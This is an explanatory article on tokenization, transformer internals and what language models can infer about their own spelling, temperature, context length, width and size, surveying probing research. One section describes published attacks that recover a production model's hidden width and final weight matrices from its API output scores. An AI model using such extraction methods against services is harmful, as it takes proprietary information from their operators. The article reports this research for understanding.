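# What language models know about their own tokens, architecture and size

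## How text, tokens and context windows work

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one token at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Tokens are usually whole words or parts of words, and each token in a model's vocabulary has its own number. Before any text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each one with its number, so the network doesn't receive the letters themselves. Its input also doesn't necessarily include how many layers or learned weights it has, or how long a text it can take in.

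People ask language models how many letters a word has, how long an answer will be, and which model is answering. The models are sometimes right. Researchers have tried to find out how much models can know about such things and where that knowledge comes from, and one proposal is to withhold it by removing technical documents from the training data. Following this research requires some understanding of how language models work.

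### From a sentence to the next token

The programmer Simon Willison looked up the words of the 23-character sentence "The dog eats the apples" in the tokenizer of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. He got five tokens, numbered as follows: 464 for "The", 3290 for "dog", 25365 for "eats", 262 for "the" and 22514 for "apples". Every token after the first includes the space before it. "The" at the start and "the" in the middle are separate entries in the vocabulary, and their numbers don't indicate that they are the same word.

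The network uses each token's number to find that token's row in a large table. The row is the token's embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that training has adjusted without comparing spellings. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, explains that tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings, so "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "democracy".

The model combines each embedding with information about the token's position, because the later layers have no built-in way to track word order. Each layer then has an attention step and a feed-forward step. The attention step computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It multiplies the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the resulting scores determine how much of each value goes into the new representation. The feed-forward step transforms the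 numbers at each position separately. The layer adds both results to the numbers that came in and passes the sum to the next layer, so after a few layers the numbers at "eats" also carry information about the dog. Researchers call these internal numbers activations.

After the last layer, the model turns the activations at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine outside the network picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

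### Where the tokens come from

Most current vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, a data-compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to splitting words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The method starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. Their toy corpus contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times, with a mark, shown below as a dot, at the end of each word.

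The pair e+s occurs in "newest" and "widest", so its count is 6 + 3 = 9. The pairs s+t and t+dot also have a count of 9, and the published code picks whichever tied pair it processes first.

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | l o w ·, l o w e r ·, n e w e s t ·, w i d e s t · |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | l o w ·, l o w e r ·, n e w es t ·, w i d es t · |
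| 2 | es + t | 9 | l o w ·, l o w e r ·, n e w est ·, w i d est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | l o w ·, l o w e r ·, n e w est·, w i d est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo w ·, lo w e r ·, n e w est·, w i d est· |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low ·, low e r ·, n e w est·, w i d est· |

Each merge can change the counts for the next. The pair w+e occurred eight times at first, but only twice after the first merge absorbed the second e of "newest". The corpus started with eleven symbols (ten letters and the dot), so five merges bring the vocabulary to sixteen. The rules also apply to words that weren't in the corpus, so "lowest" becomes "low" plus "est". After five more merges, "newest" is a single token, while the rarer "widest" is still in three pieces.

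Each finished symbol then gets a number, and the number holds no record of the merges behind it. (Controlled training runs can test whether the merge rules still leave a mark on what a model learns about spelling.)

Language models' vocabularies hold roughly 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry" (tokens 496, 675 and 15717), according to legoktm's 2024 blog post *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?*. Other tokenizers split the word differently; *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives "st", "raw" and "berry". Longer words vary more. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Roberts, Han and Albanie ran "antidisestablishmentarianism" through many tokenizers and got between four and nine tokens. A preceding space can also change how a single tokenizer splits a word. *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022) shows "signature"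 as two tokens, "sign" and "ature", but as one when a space precedes it. Many people blame tokenization for models' mistakes in counting letters, though *CharBench* (2025) found other properties that correlate more strongly with performance.

### The window, the weights and the settings

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once, counting both input and output. Barolo lists GPT-5's context window as 400,000 tokens, with 272,000 for input and 128,000 for output. These are the model's own tokens, so the figure does not correspond to a fixed amount of text. Roberts and colleagues found that the number of characters per token differed by 20 to 50 percent between tokenizers on most kinds of text. They also found that, for most models, it differed by nearly a factor of ten between emojis and ordinary prose or code.

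The parameter count is the number of learned weights in the network, and some models have hundreds of billions. It can have more than one correct value. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token. Layers are the stacked processing blocks described above, and current models have from a dozen to more than a hundred.

Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is. The sampler in effect raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. In Barolo's hypothetical example, a model continuing the text "The study found that" assigns a probability of 8 percent to "participants" and 6 percent to "women", which gives odds of 4 to 3. A temperature of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, 0.5 raises them to 16 to 9, and 2 lowers them to about 1.15 to 1.

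A system prompt is text that the operator of a service places ahead of the user's messages, usually with instructions on how the model should behave. Post-training follows the initial training on a large text corpus. It uses example conversations and human preferences to turn a model that completes text into an assistant, and it often teaches the model its name and maker.

The network receives only token embeddings and position information as input. The operator's software feeds in the system prompt as tokens, and the user's messages and the model's own earlier words arrive the same way. The input does not include the tokenizer's merge rules, or the letters inside a token unless someone types them with spaces between, which makes each letter its own token. The window size, number of layers and parameter count are properties of the network, and they appear in the input only if someone writes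 them there. Temperature acts after the last layer, so the network receives the sampled tokens but not the temperature setting. Post-training changes the weights, so a model can give its own name even when the name has not come up in the conversation.

### What "the model knows" can mean

Saying that a model knows "strawberry" has three r's can mean several things. The information may be present in the model's internal numbers, so that an outsider could recover it. The model may use the information, so that its behaviour on some task, such as correcting a misspelling, depends on it. Or the model may be able to state it when asked. One can be true without the others. A fact can be recoverable from the internal numbers without affecting what the model does, and a model can write "three" because the question and its answer appeared many times in its training data.

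Measurements also show that the information present in a model's activations can differ from the information it uses. The 2025 experiments in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a study of image models that count objects, found mismatches in both directions. In the last layer, the count was easy to read from the activations for the parts of the image that contained the objects, but swapping those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, swapping activations did change the answer, although the count was hard to read there.

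To find out whether a model's internal numbers contain a piece of information, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. To test whether embeddings carry information about the letter r, for example, a researcher collects embeddings for thousands of tokens, labels each by whether the token contains an r, trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of internal numbers, W and b are learned parameters, and g turns the result into a prediction.

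A probe's high accuracy is not enough to show that a model encodes a property, because the probe can learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model. As a control, they gave every word a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The second probe's score on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe was also much better at memorising.

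Even a well-controlled probe shows only that a network contains some information, not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that adds three numbers. Given 2, 3 and 4, it computes the intermediate values 2 + 3 = 5, 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, and 4. Its output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so it outputs 9 and the other two values have no effect. A probe would read the sum of the first two inputs perfectly from the first intermediate value, but erasing that value would not change the output.

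Something similar happens in a full-sized model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model. The model was judging statements true or false under instructions to deceive. The team split the activations into thousands of simpler components and removed some of them. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many the team removed. Removing components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. When the team chose components on half the statements and measured the effect on the other half, the gap narrowed to about 12 versus 8.5 percent, so the larger figures probably overstate the difference.

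To show that a model uses information in its activations, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, warns that if erasing the information doesn't change the behaviour, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

### How a model could come by facts about itself

A told fact is one that a model gets from documents, later training or its prompt. If a developer's web page gives the size of a context window and the page is in the training data, the model can repeat the figure as it would any other fact. An inferable fact is one that a model could work out from patterns in its training data or its own output. Temperature may be inferable, since a very high setting produces visibly erratic text and the model processes its earlier output as it generates more.

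But anyone else reading that erratic text could draw the same conclusion. With privileged access, the model would have a way of knowing about itself that gives it an advantage over an outside observer with the same public evidence. A correct answer alone doesn't prove privileged access, so the test needs a comparison, for instance with a second model that has the same documents and transcripts but no access to the first model's activations.

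Evidence for privileged access is mixed. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's activations, and the model sometimes noticed without being trained to do so. They also report that standard benchmarks for putting activations into words can be solved without access to the activations. They conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Noticing an inserted concept is also quite different from knowing a fixed fact, such as how many layers the network has, because it concerns a temporary internal state.

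## Which facts about itself a model could infer without being told

A model can infer a fact about itself only if the fact leaves a trace in something its answers depend on, which means either its weights, fitted to a large body of text in training, or the text in its context window. One way to sort the candidates is to imagine changing a single fact and ask whether the training text or the context would be different. If GPT-2's tokenizer split words in other places, the network would train on different sequences of token numbers, but if GPT-2 had one more layer, its training text would be the same.

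To report a fact about itself from a trace, a model has to connect the trace with the words and units people use, and it has to treat the fact as one about itself. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) calls this second requirement self-locating knowledge. Its example is Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. If the story says that Pitt needs daily medication, he won't go looking for it, because he doesn't know he is Pitt. Similarly, a model could learn from technical papers how language models work and apply none of it to itself.

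Experiments with GPT-3 also suggest that reading a fact once may not be enough for a model to use it. Researchers gave GPT-3 extra training on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked it to reply as Pangolin, with no mention of German in the prompt. When the training set repeated each description word for word, accuracy was about zero. When a tenth of the examples were paraphrases, the model beat the 2 percent it scored without the extra training. Accuracy also rose with model size, so newer models may need fewer paraphrases.

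The table applies the test to seven facts. The entries come from reasoning about how tokenizers, networks and samplers work, and experiments bear on only some of them.

| Fact | Possible trace | What else the model needs to turn the trace into a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in tokens | Text that shows a word both whole and in pieces, such as spelled-out words and typos | Enough of these passages for the token in question |
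| Merge rules | Which tokens occur side by side and which never do | The idea of a tokenizer, and a way to write down where a token ends |
| Vocabulary size | Only the tokens that turn up in training | A count of different tokens, which predicting the next one never requires |
| Maximum context length | Positions past a certain point never occur in training | A link between position and a number of tokens, and a reason to think the range seen in training is the limit |
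| Sampling temperature | Unlikely choices in the model's own earlier output | Enough output to judge by, and some idea of what each setting produces |
| Number of layers | None in the training text; at most, which problems the model fails | Published results by depth, and its own results |
| Parameter count | None in the training text; at most, how much the model gets right | Published results by size, and its own results |

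### Letters, merges and vocabulary

Suppose every English text spelled "dog" as "dgo" and the tokenizer kept the same number for the word. The network's input would change only where the text breaks the word up or depends on its letters: a spelling lesson that lists the letters, a typo, or an alphabetical list, where the word would come before "dirt" instead of after it. Passages like these connect the token for the whole word with the tokens for its letters. They are scattered through the training data, and common words should have more of them than rare ones. Researchers have used probes to measure how much of this spelling information ends up in embeddings.

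Merge rules determine which tokens the network receives throughout its training text. In the toy corpus of "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", the fifth merge joins "lo" and "w". After that merge, the tokenizer never produces "lo" followed by "w" inside a word. A model that learns which tokens follow which will also learn that this pair doesn't occur there.

The gap doesn't always identify the rule. The pairs e+s and s+t tied for first place in that corpus. If the code had picked s+t, the next merges could have built "est" from "e" and "st", and all four words would have ended up in the same pieces. A model trained only on those words couldn't infer which rule the tokenizer used. A word like "step" would distinguish the rules, since only the tokenizer that picked s+t would join its first two letters. In a corpus of billions of words, almost every rule should make a difference somewhere.

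A model would have less evidence from which to infer its vocabulary size. Adding an entry for a string that never occurs in the training text leaves that text unchanged. Training does lower the new entry's score, because it is never the correct next token, and anyone with the weights can count the rows of the embedding table. But the network can choose among tokens without counting them.

### Temperature

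The operator sets the temperature when the model runs, so no training document can contain its current value. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that the model has no direct access to the setting and that developers don't train the model to detect it. The model can infer the temperature only from its own earlier output. Comșa and Shanahan still count an accurate report of the temperature as a minimal kind of introspection, because their definition requires only a causal chain from the internal state to the report.

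A model would often need more than a few tokens of its own output to infer its sampling temperature. Suppose that at every step it gives one token a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent. The sampler picks the less likely token about 1 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 10 percent at 1, and 25 percent at 2. After a hundred steps, the three settings would be easy to tell apart. After five steps they often wouldn't be, because the likely token would have come up every time in 94, 59 and 24 percent of cases respectively. Temperature can be harder to infer from real text. A short factual answer may have only one plausible continuation at each step, so it looks much the same at any ordinary temperature. Samplers can also discard unlikely tokens altogether, which makes a high temperature look lower.

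The model might have an advantage over an outside reader in inferring its sampling temperature, because it computed the probabilities from which the sampler chose, and its later computations can use some of the activations that produced them. So temperature is one of the few facts in the table to which a model could in principle have privileged access. It would take experiments to find out whether models use this advantage.

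### Why behaviour can't fix the parameter count

Adding a unit to the feed-forward step of one layer in a trained network changes no later number in the network if the unit's output weights are all zero. The unit combines the activations it receives into a single value, multiplies that value by its output weights, and adds the products to the activations that go on to the next layer. When the weights are zero, the products are zero whatever value the unit computes.

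Adding a unit that never affects a network's output gives the network more parameters without changing its behaviour. If each position has 4,096 activations, the new unit adds 4,096 incoming weights, one constant called a bias, and 4,096 output weights, or 8,193 parameters in total. When asked "How many parameters do you have?", the original and enlarged networks assign the same probability to every possible reply, and any given reply can be right for at most one of them. They also behave identically on every other question or task, so a network's exact parameter count can't be determined from its behaviour.

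In *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, Gesmundo and Maile (2023) proved that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, allow six such enlargements. These can add feed-forward units, attention heads or whole layers, or increase the size of each head's output, the size of queries and keys, or the number of activations at each position. For example, a new layer whose output weights and biases are all zero adds nothing to its input and passes it on unchanged. The argument therefore also covers the number of layers.

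This work was meant to let developers enlarge a model without losing what it has already learned. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) applied the idea to Meta's Llama models by inserting new blocks whose output matrices were set to zero. The enlarged model gave the same output as the original until further training changed the new weights.

Access to its own activations wouldn't help the model. A researcher who inspects the network can see the added unit's activation and count it, but nothing later in the network receives information from it, so it can't influence what the model writes.

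One objection is that training rarely produces weights of exactly zero. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studied much simpler networks with a single layer of hidden units, and described those with redundant units as a "vanishing minority" of all possible weight settings. Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function of any other such network determines its weights, apart from the order of the units and certain changes of sign. So someone who knew such a network's complete function, and could assume it had no redundant units, could work out exactly how many units it had.

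That is a fair limit on the argument, but I don't think it rescues exact self-knowledge of size.

A real language model may have idle units. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through OPT, a family of open models from Meta. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter version, over 70 percent of the feed-forward units never activated. Some of these units may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the test, but their weights, which are included in the parameter count, had no effect on the output for any of that text.

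A rough estimate of size is easier to defend. A model may have read published test results for models of many sizes, and if it also had its own results, it could compare them to estimate its size. Its own results don't exist until it has been trained, so it would have to get them from further training or the prompt. Marking its own answers is a poor substitute, because a model that misremembers a fact may also mark the wrong answer as correct.

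The published results also go out of date. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, so that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on reasoning tests. If the newer model's training data contained only the 2023 results for comparison, the model would overestimate its size tenfold.

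Stored facts are a more reliable guide to a model's size. A model can't work out the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to store it. Li estimates that picking one year out of about 500 takes roughly 9 bits, and that networks store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A million such facts would then need at least 2.25 million parameters. This is only a minimum, since idle units store nothing. Even after calibration on 93 open models of known size, the 90 percent interval for Li's estimates is about a factor of three in either direction. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, also claims only lower bounds.

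### Why the context window is hard to infer

Models train on passages of limited length, so during training the network never processes a token beyond a certain position. The effect of this limit depends on how the model represents position. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the two main schemes. GPT-2 has a table with one learned row per position, so it cannot represent the position of a token past the last row. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with position, so that attention responds to the distance between two tokens. This scheme has no fixed last position, and developers can extend it to longer texts by adjusting the angles.

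*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) tested models on a task that isolates selecting tokens by position. Rotary models applied the rule exactly beyond their training range, while models with absolute positions did not. Training length may therefore be easier to detect in older models with absolute positions than in current rotary ones, though a single narrow task isn't enough to establish this.

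Models can also encode how far into the text they are. In the smallest OPT model, Voita and colleagues found ten units in the second layer that respond to particular ranges of positions, regardless of the text, and together cover all 2,048 positions. Larger OPT models encode position less explicitly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that even models without any position encoding can learn absolute position implicitly.

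A signal for the current position doesn't indicate where the context window ends. Suppose a company offers one model with rotary position embeddings as two products, with limits of 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. The products behave identically on every prompt that fits both, including in their answers to "How long is your context window?" They differ only on longer texts, which the smaller product's software rejects or shortens before the network receives them. In this case the model can't infer its limit, just as it can't infer its exact parameter count.

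Even a model with a good position signal has to learn to express its position as a number. To say "about 3,000 tokens", it needs examples that pair a stated count with a text of that length, such as logs that record the size of a prompt. Many of the counts in public documents will come from other models' tokenizers, which fit different amounts of text into a token, so estimates learned from them would be inaccurate. *Context Language Models* (2026) found that models' estimates of longer prompts cluster at recurring values such as 6.2K and 9.8K, perhaps because the models repeat token counts from training.

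### The width that output scores reveal

A model's hidden width, the number of activations at each position, is one architectural number that can be inferred from its output, but only by someone with access to more of that output than the model has. The network's last layer multiplies those activations by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry and one column per activation. This produces a score for each token, and a further formula turns the scores into probabilities.

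Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the output matrix's columns. Suppose a network has a width of 1, a vocabulary of three tokens, and a single column of 2, −1 and 3. An activation of 1 produces the scores 2, −1 and 3, and an activation of 0.5 produces 1, −0.5 and 1.5. Three scores could fall anywhere in three-dimensional space, but these always fall on one line. With a width of 2 they would fall on a plane, and with a width of 4,096 they fall in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 entries. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) prove this in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and show that the same restriction applies to the probabilities.

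An outsider can therefore measure the width by collecting scores for many prompts and counting the independent directions among them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) did this with random prompts. Once the number of prompts exceeds the width, each new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones. Rounding errors blur this slightly, so the team looked for the point where the strength of the directions drops sharply. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. For under $20, the team extracted the final matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, which confirmed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finlayson and colleagues put the width of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder or more expensive.

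The method measures only the width in use. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768, but Carlini and colleagues measured 757 and found that the model's scores occupy only that many dimensions. As with size, if a developer widened a network without changing its function, its scores would stay the same, and so would the measurement.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found similar low-dimensional structure in the scores of a wide range of modern models in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) studied a finer constraint in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Most models rescale the final activations to a fixed length, which places them on a sphere, and the last matrix stretches that sphere into an ellipse particular to the model. They recovered the ellipse of a model with a width of 64. The fitting time grows with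 the sixth power of the width, so a width of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long.

The model never receives these scores as input, because the sampler feeds back only the token it picks. Pasting the scores into a prompt wouldn't work either, because showing a width of 4,096 takes more than 4,096 lists of more than 4,096 scores each, or about 17 million numbers. A model that could query its own interface and run code could measure its width, but it would be using the same evidence as any outsider.

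## Spelling knowledge found in token representations

A token's spelling and embedding are the same wherever the token appears, so the embedding is a natural place for a model to store what it learns about spelling. The earliest studies to probe embeddings for spelling used older models, such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 from 2019 or earlier and GPT-J from 2021. Later studies have corrected some of the early numbers and probed newer models.

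### Spelling a token from its embedding

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy (2021) trained a small network to spell a token one character at a time from its embedding alone. Given the embedding of "cats", the network has to produce c, a, t and s in turn. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others, keeping the embeddings fixed throughout.

The probe correctly spelled 31.8 percent of the unseen tokens from the embeddings of RoBERTa-Large, a model that learned by filling in masked words, and 32.9 percent from those of GPT-2 Medium. With AraBERT, an Arabic model, it reached 40.9 percent, possibly because AraBERT's tokens are shorter. With random vectors in place of embeddings, it spelled no tokens correctly, so general patterns in English spelling can't explain the result.

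Some of the probe's accuracy came from training words related to the test words. A probe that has seen the embedding of "dog" together with its spelling can guess the spelling of "dogs" because the two embeddings are similar. Itzhak and Levy therefore removed from the training set the 20 tokens most similar to each test token, and then every token that shared a root with a test token. The share of test tokens that the probe spelled exactly fell to 17.7 percent for RoBERTa-Large and 16.5 percent for GPT-2 Medium, about half the paper's headline figure of up to a third of the vocabulary.

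Many of the probe's wrong answers were partly right. Given the embeddings of "Reed" and "break", it wrote "Redd" and "breach", though for "find" it wrote "wive". It was much more accurate on short tokens. Without the filters, it reproduced most tokens of two to four characters. After Itzhak and Levy removed the similar tokens, it rarely got a token of six or more characters right.

A probe may fail to spell a token even if the token's embedding encodes its letters. CharacterBERT builds each word's embedding from the word's letters, yet the probe spelled only 12.9 percent of its words correctly under the strictest filter, compared with 9.9 percent for RoBERTa-Base. Itzhak and Levy also trained a set of embeddings solely for spelling, and a new probe spelled 93.5 percent of unseen tokens correctly from them. The probe can evidently spell well when the embeddings hold the letters in a convenient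 form, so its low scores on ordinary models are better read as a minimum estimate of the spelling information in their embeddings.

### Whether teaching a model to spell helps it

Itzhak and Levy then trained a model with RoBERTa-Large's architecture on English Wikipedia for 24 hours, once starting from the spelling-trained embeddings and once from random ones. After the first 1,000 of about 16,000 training steps, the two models' validation losses (their prediction errors on held-out text) never differed by more than 0.01. Itzhak and Levy concluded that a model can learn on its own whatever spelling it needs to predict text.

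In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) made spelling a permanent part of each embedding, rather than just a starting value that training can overwrite. Each embedding is the average of an ordinary learned embedding and a second vector computed from the token's first 16 bytes (for English, its first 16 letters) and their positions. In models of 40 to 800 million parameters, this lowered the test loss about as much as 8 percent more computation would have. The advantage did not shrink when they trained one of the smaller models on ten times more data.

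The two results differ less than they seem to. For the largest model, the loss fell by 0.015, from 2.912 to 2.897. That difference would be hard to see in Itzhak and Levy's curves, although the two losses aren't strictly comparable, because one model filled in masked words and the other predicted the next token. Most of the gain didn't depend on letter order. When Rabe and colleagues dropped the position information, so that the second vector recorded only which letters a token contains, the loss was 2.899.

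### Testing for one letter at a time

The probes in *What do tokens know about their characters* had an easier task, because each one decides only whether a token contains a particular letter. Half of the tokens contain the letter, so guessing gets about half of them right. The team put words with the same root either all in the training set or all in the test set, so that a probe couldn't get "dogs" right just because it had trained on "dog". Results are F1 scores, which combine the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of tokens containing the letter that it finds. The maximum is 100.

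The paper reports an average F1 of 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, compared with 48.4 for random vectors. RoBERTa scored 86.4 and GPT-2 84.3. GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector and has no further layers, scored 67.6.

The team also probed Multilingual BART in four scripts. It scored 81.4 for Cyrillic, 81.0 for English letters, 78.6 for Devanagari and 76.4 for Arabic, while random vectors scored between 39 and 52. The team could not keep words with the same root together in these tests, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

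For GPT-J, a letter's position in the token mattered little. The probes detected 95.2 percent of first letters and 94.5 percent of second letters, and they still beat chance on letters ten or more characters in. They did better on short tokens than on long ones. Rare letters were the easiest to detect. J, W, X, Q and Z all scored over 93, while the vowels U, A, O and E scored between 83 and 86.

These probes did no better on frequent tokens than on rare ones, and possibly a little worse. Itzhak and Levy's spelling probe did better on frequent tokens, but frequent tokens also tend to be short, and short tokens are much easier to spell out in full. Itzhak and Levy said they could not tell whether frequency or length mattered more.

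### The correction to the headline figures

The average of 93.7 doesn't fit the scores for individual letters. Suppose that J, W, X, Q and Z had all scored a perfect 100, the four vowels 86, and each of the other 17 letters 93. The average would still be only 93.3. (This assumes that no other letter scored above 93, as the paper implies.)

Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, offer an explanation based on the earlier paper's chart of scores by letter. They conclude that that paper's headline figures are the results for the letter z alone. The earlier paper describes the figures as averages over all 26 letters, so this is still an interpretation, but the arithmetic supports it.

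Sato and Sasano also found that a probe could beat chance by using token length, without any information about letters. Embeddings carry information about length, and longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. Sato and Sasano measured the models again with all letters included, first with randomly chosen tokens and then with tokens chosen so that those with and without the letter had the same mix of lengths.

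| Model | Headline F1 in *What do tokens know about their characters* | Accuracy, all letters | Accuracy, all letters, lengths matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93.7 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-2 | 84.3 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
| BERT (uncased) | 77.5 | 69.1 | 67.1 |

Matching the lengths lowers the scores by two to four points. The drop from the first column to the second is larger and may have several causes. Sato and Sasano pool all test tokens and report plain accuracy. Common letters such as e have more test tokens than rare ones, and the earlier probes did worst on these common letters, so pooling lowers the average.

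The last column gives the best of the three estimates. Using GPT-J's embeddings, a probe can correctly answer about five in six yes-or-no questions about a letter. Using BERT's, it can correctly answer two in three, while random guessing would get one in two.

Accuracy on the matched test also falls as tokens get longer. In a small model that Sato and Sasano trained for experiments with altered text and tokenizers, it was 80.4 percent for tokens of up to three letters, 66.7 percent for tokens of five letters and 62.3 percent for tokens of seven or more letters, which made up 43 percent of the vocabulary.

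### Length, substrings and the order of letters

Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, probed 12 English and Japanese models for other properties of a token's written form. They found that token length was fairly easy to recover from newer models. The probe's typical error was about 0.6 characters with LLaMA2-7B, Meta's 2023 model, and about 3 with Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a fixed vector.

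Letter order was harder to predict. Hiraoka and Okazaki trained a separate probe for each letter position in a token, up to the tenth, counting from the start or from the end. With LLaMA2-7B, the probes were right 51 percent of the time counting from the start and 42 percent counting from the end. Accuracy was highest at the edges of a token and fell below 50 percent further in. The last two letters were slightly easier than the first two, probably because English endings such as "-ly" are related to a word's grammatical role.

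The probe also received the embeddings of two tokens and predicted whether one was a substring of the other, as "ord" is of "word". Every model scored above 97.5, even Word2Vec. Hiraoka and Okazaki concluded that embeddings hold this information, but a probe that always answered "no" would also have scored close to 100 on their measure, because they tested all possible pairs of tokens and almost none of them match.

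*What do tokens know about their characters* includes a stricter version of the substring test, in which half of the pairs were matches and the other half used a decoy of the same length as the true substring. GPT-J's embeddings scored 86.6 and random vectors scored 70.0. Random vectors scored this high because some strings, such as "en", occur in far more words than others, and a probe can learn which ones. GPT-J's embeddings do help, but much less than the near-perfect scores suggest.

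Hiraoka and Okazaki also compared what a probe could recover from a model's activations with the model's own answers. They gave the chat version of LLaMA2-7B the start of a sentence about the number of characters in a word and took the most probable number as its answer. The model's F1 was 21 on a list of 1,000 common words. A probe on the same model's activations had scored 46 on a much longer list, which should have been harder. The activations therefore contained information about word length that the model's answers didn't reflect.

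### Where in the network the spelling appears

Some models spell well even though their embeddings hold little information about the order of letters. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested four models with about 7 billion parameters each. They showed each model three examples, such as "hello : h e l l o", and then gave it a new word to spell. Every test word was a single token of at least five letters, so the tokenizer couldn't reveal an ending by splitting it off. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4 percent of its tokens correctly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.9 percent correctly. All four models got the first letter right more than 94 percent of the time and the fifth more than 70 percent of the time.

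Probes on the same models' embeddings were much less accurate at spelling than the models themselves. For three of the models, the probe identified the first letter more than 80 percent of the time, but its accuracy fell with each later letter, and the gap between the probe and the model widened. For Amber, the probe did poorly even on the first letter.

Hiraoka and Inui then trained probes on the activations after every layer. To test for the third letter of "token", for example, they used the activations from the point where the text read "token : t o" and the model was about to write the k. Except in Amber, probe accuracy was fairly high in the early layers, dropped in the middle ones and then rose sharply at what they call the breakthrough. This came about 45 percent of the way through LLaMA3-8B and later in Gemma-7B.

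In three of the four models, the breakthrough came at the layer with the most attention on the word being spelled. This suggests that the model brings in information from the word's position at that layer to produce the next letter. Hiraoka and Inui also identified the feed-forward units that contributed most to each letter. These were concentrated in the middle layers for the first letter and near the end of the network for later letters. In LLaMA3-8B, switching off the 100 most influential units for the third, fourth or fifth letter harmed spelling more than switching off those for the first or second.

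The high accuracy in the last layers is less informative. The activations in those layers have to determine the next token, so a probe largely detects the letter the model is about to write.

### Why a model can spell what its embeddings don't show

A model can spell a token whose embedding doesn't contain its letters, as long as that embedding differs from every other token's. Later layers can then recognise the token, and their weights can supply the letters, much as they supply "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

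A probe on a model's token embeddings can identify the letters in tokens the probe wasn't trained on only if tokens that share a letter also have something in common in their embeddings. If a model had memorised the spelling of every token as a separate fact, the probe would fail on these new tokens, but the model would still spell them all correctly.

The embedding studies also gave their probes tasks of very different difficulty. A probe that predicts which letters a word contains can give the same answers for "listen" and "silent", which have the same six letters, but a probe that names the third letter or spells the whole word must distinguish them.

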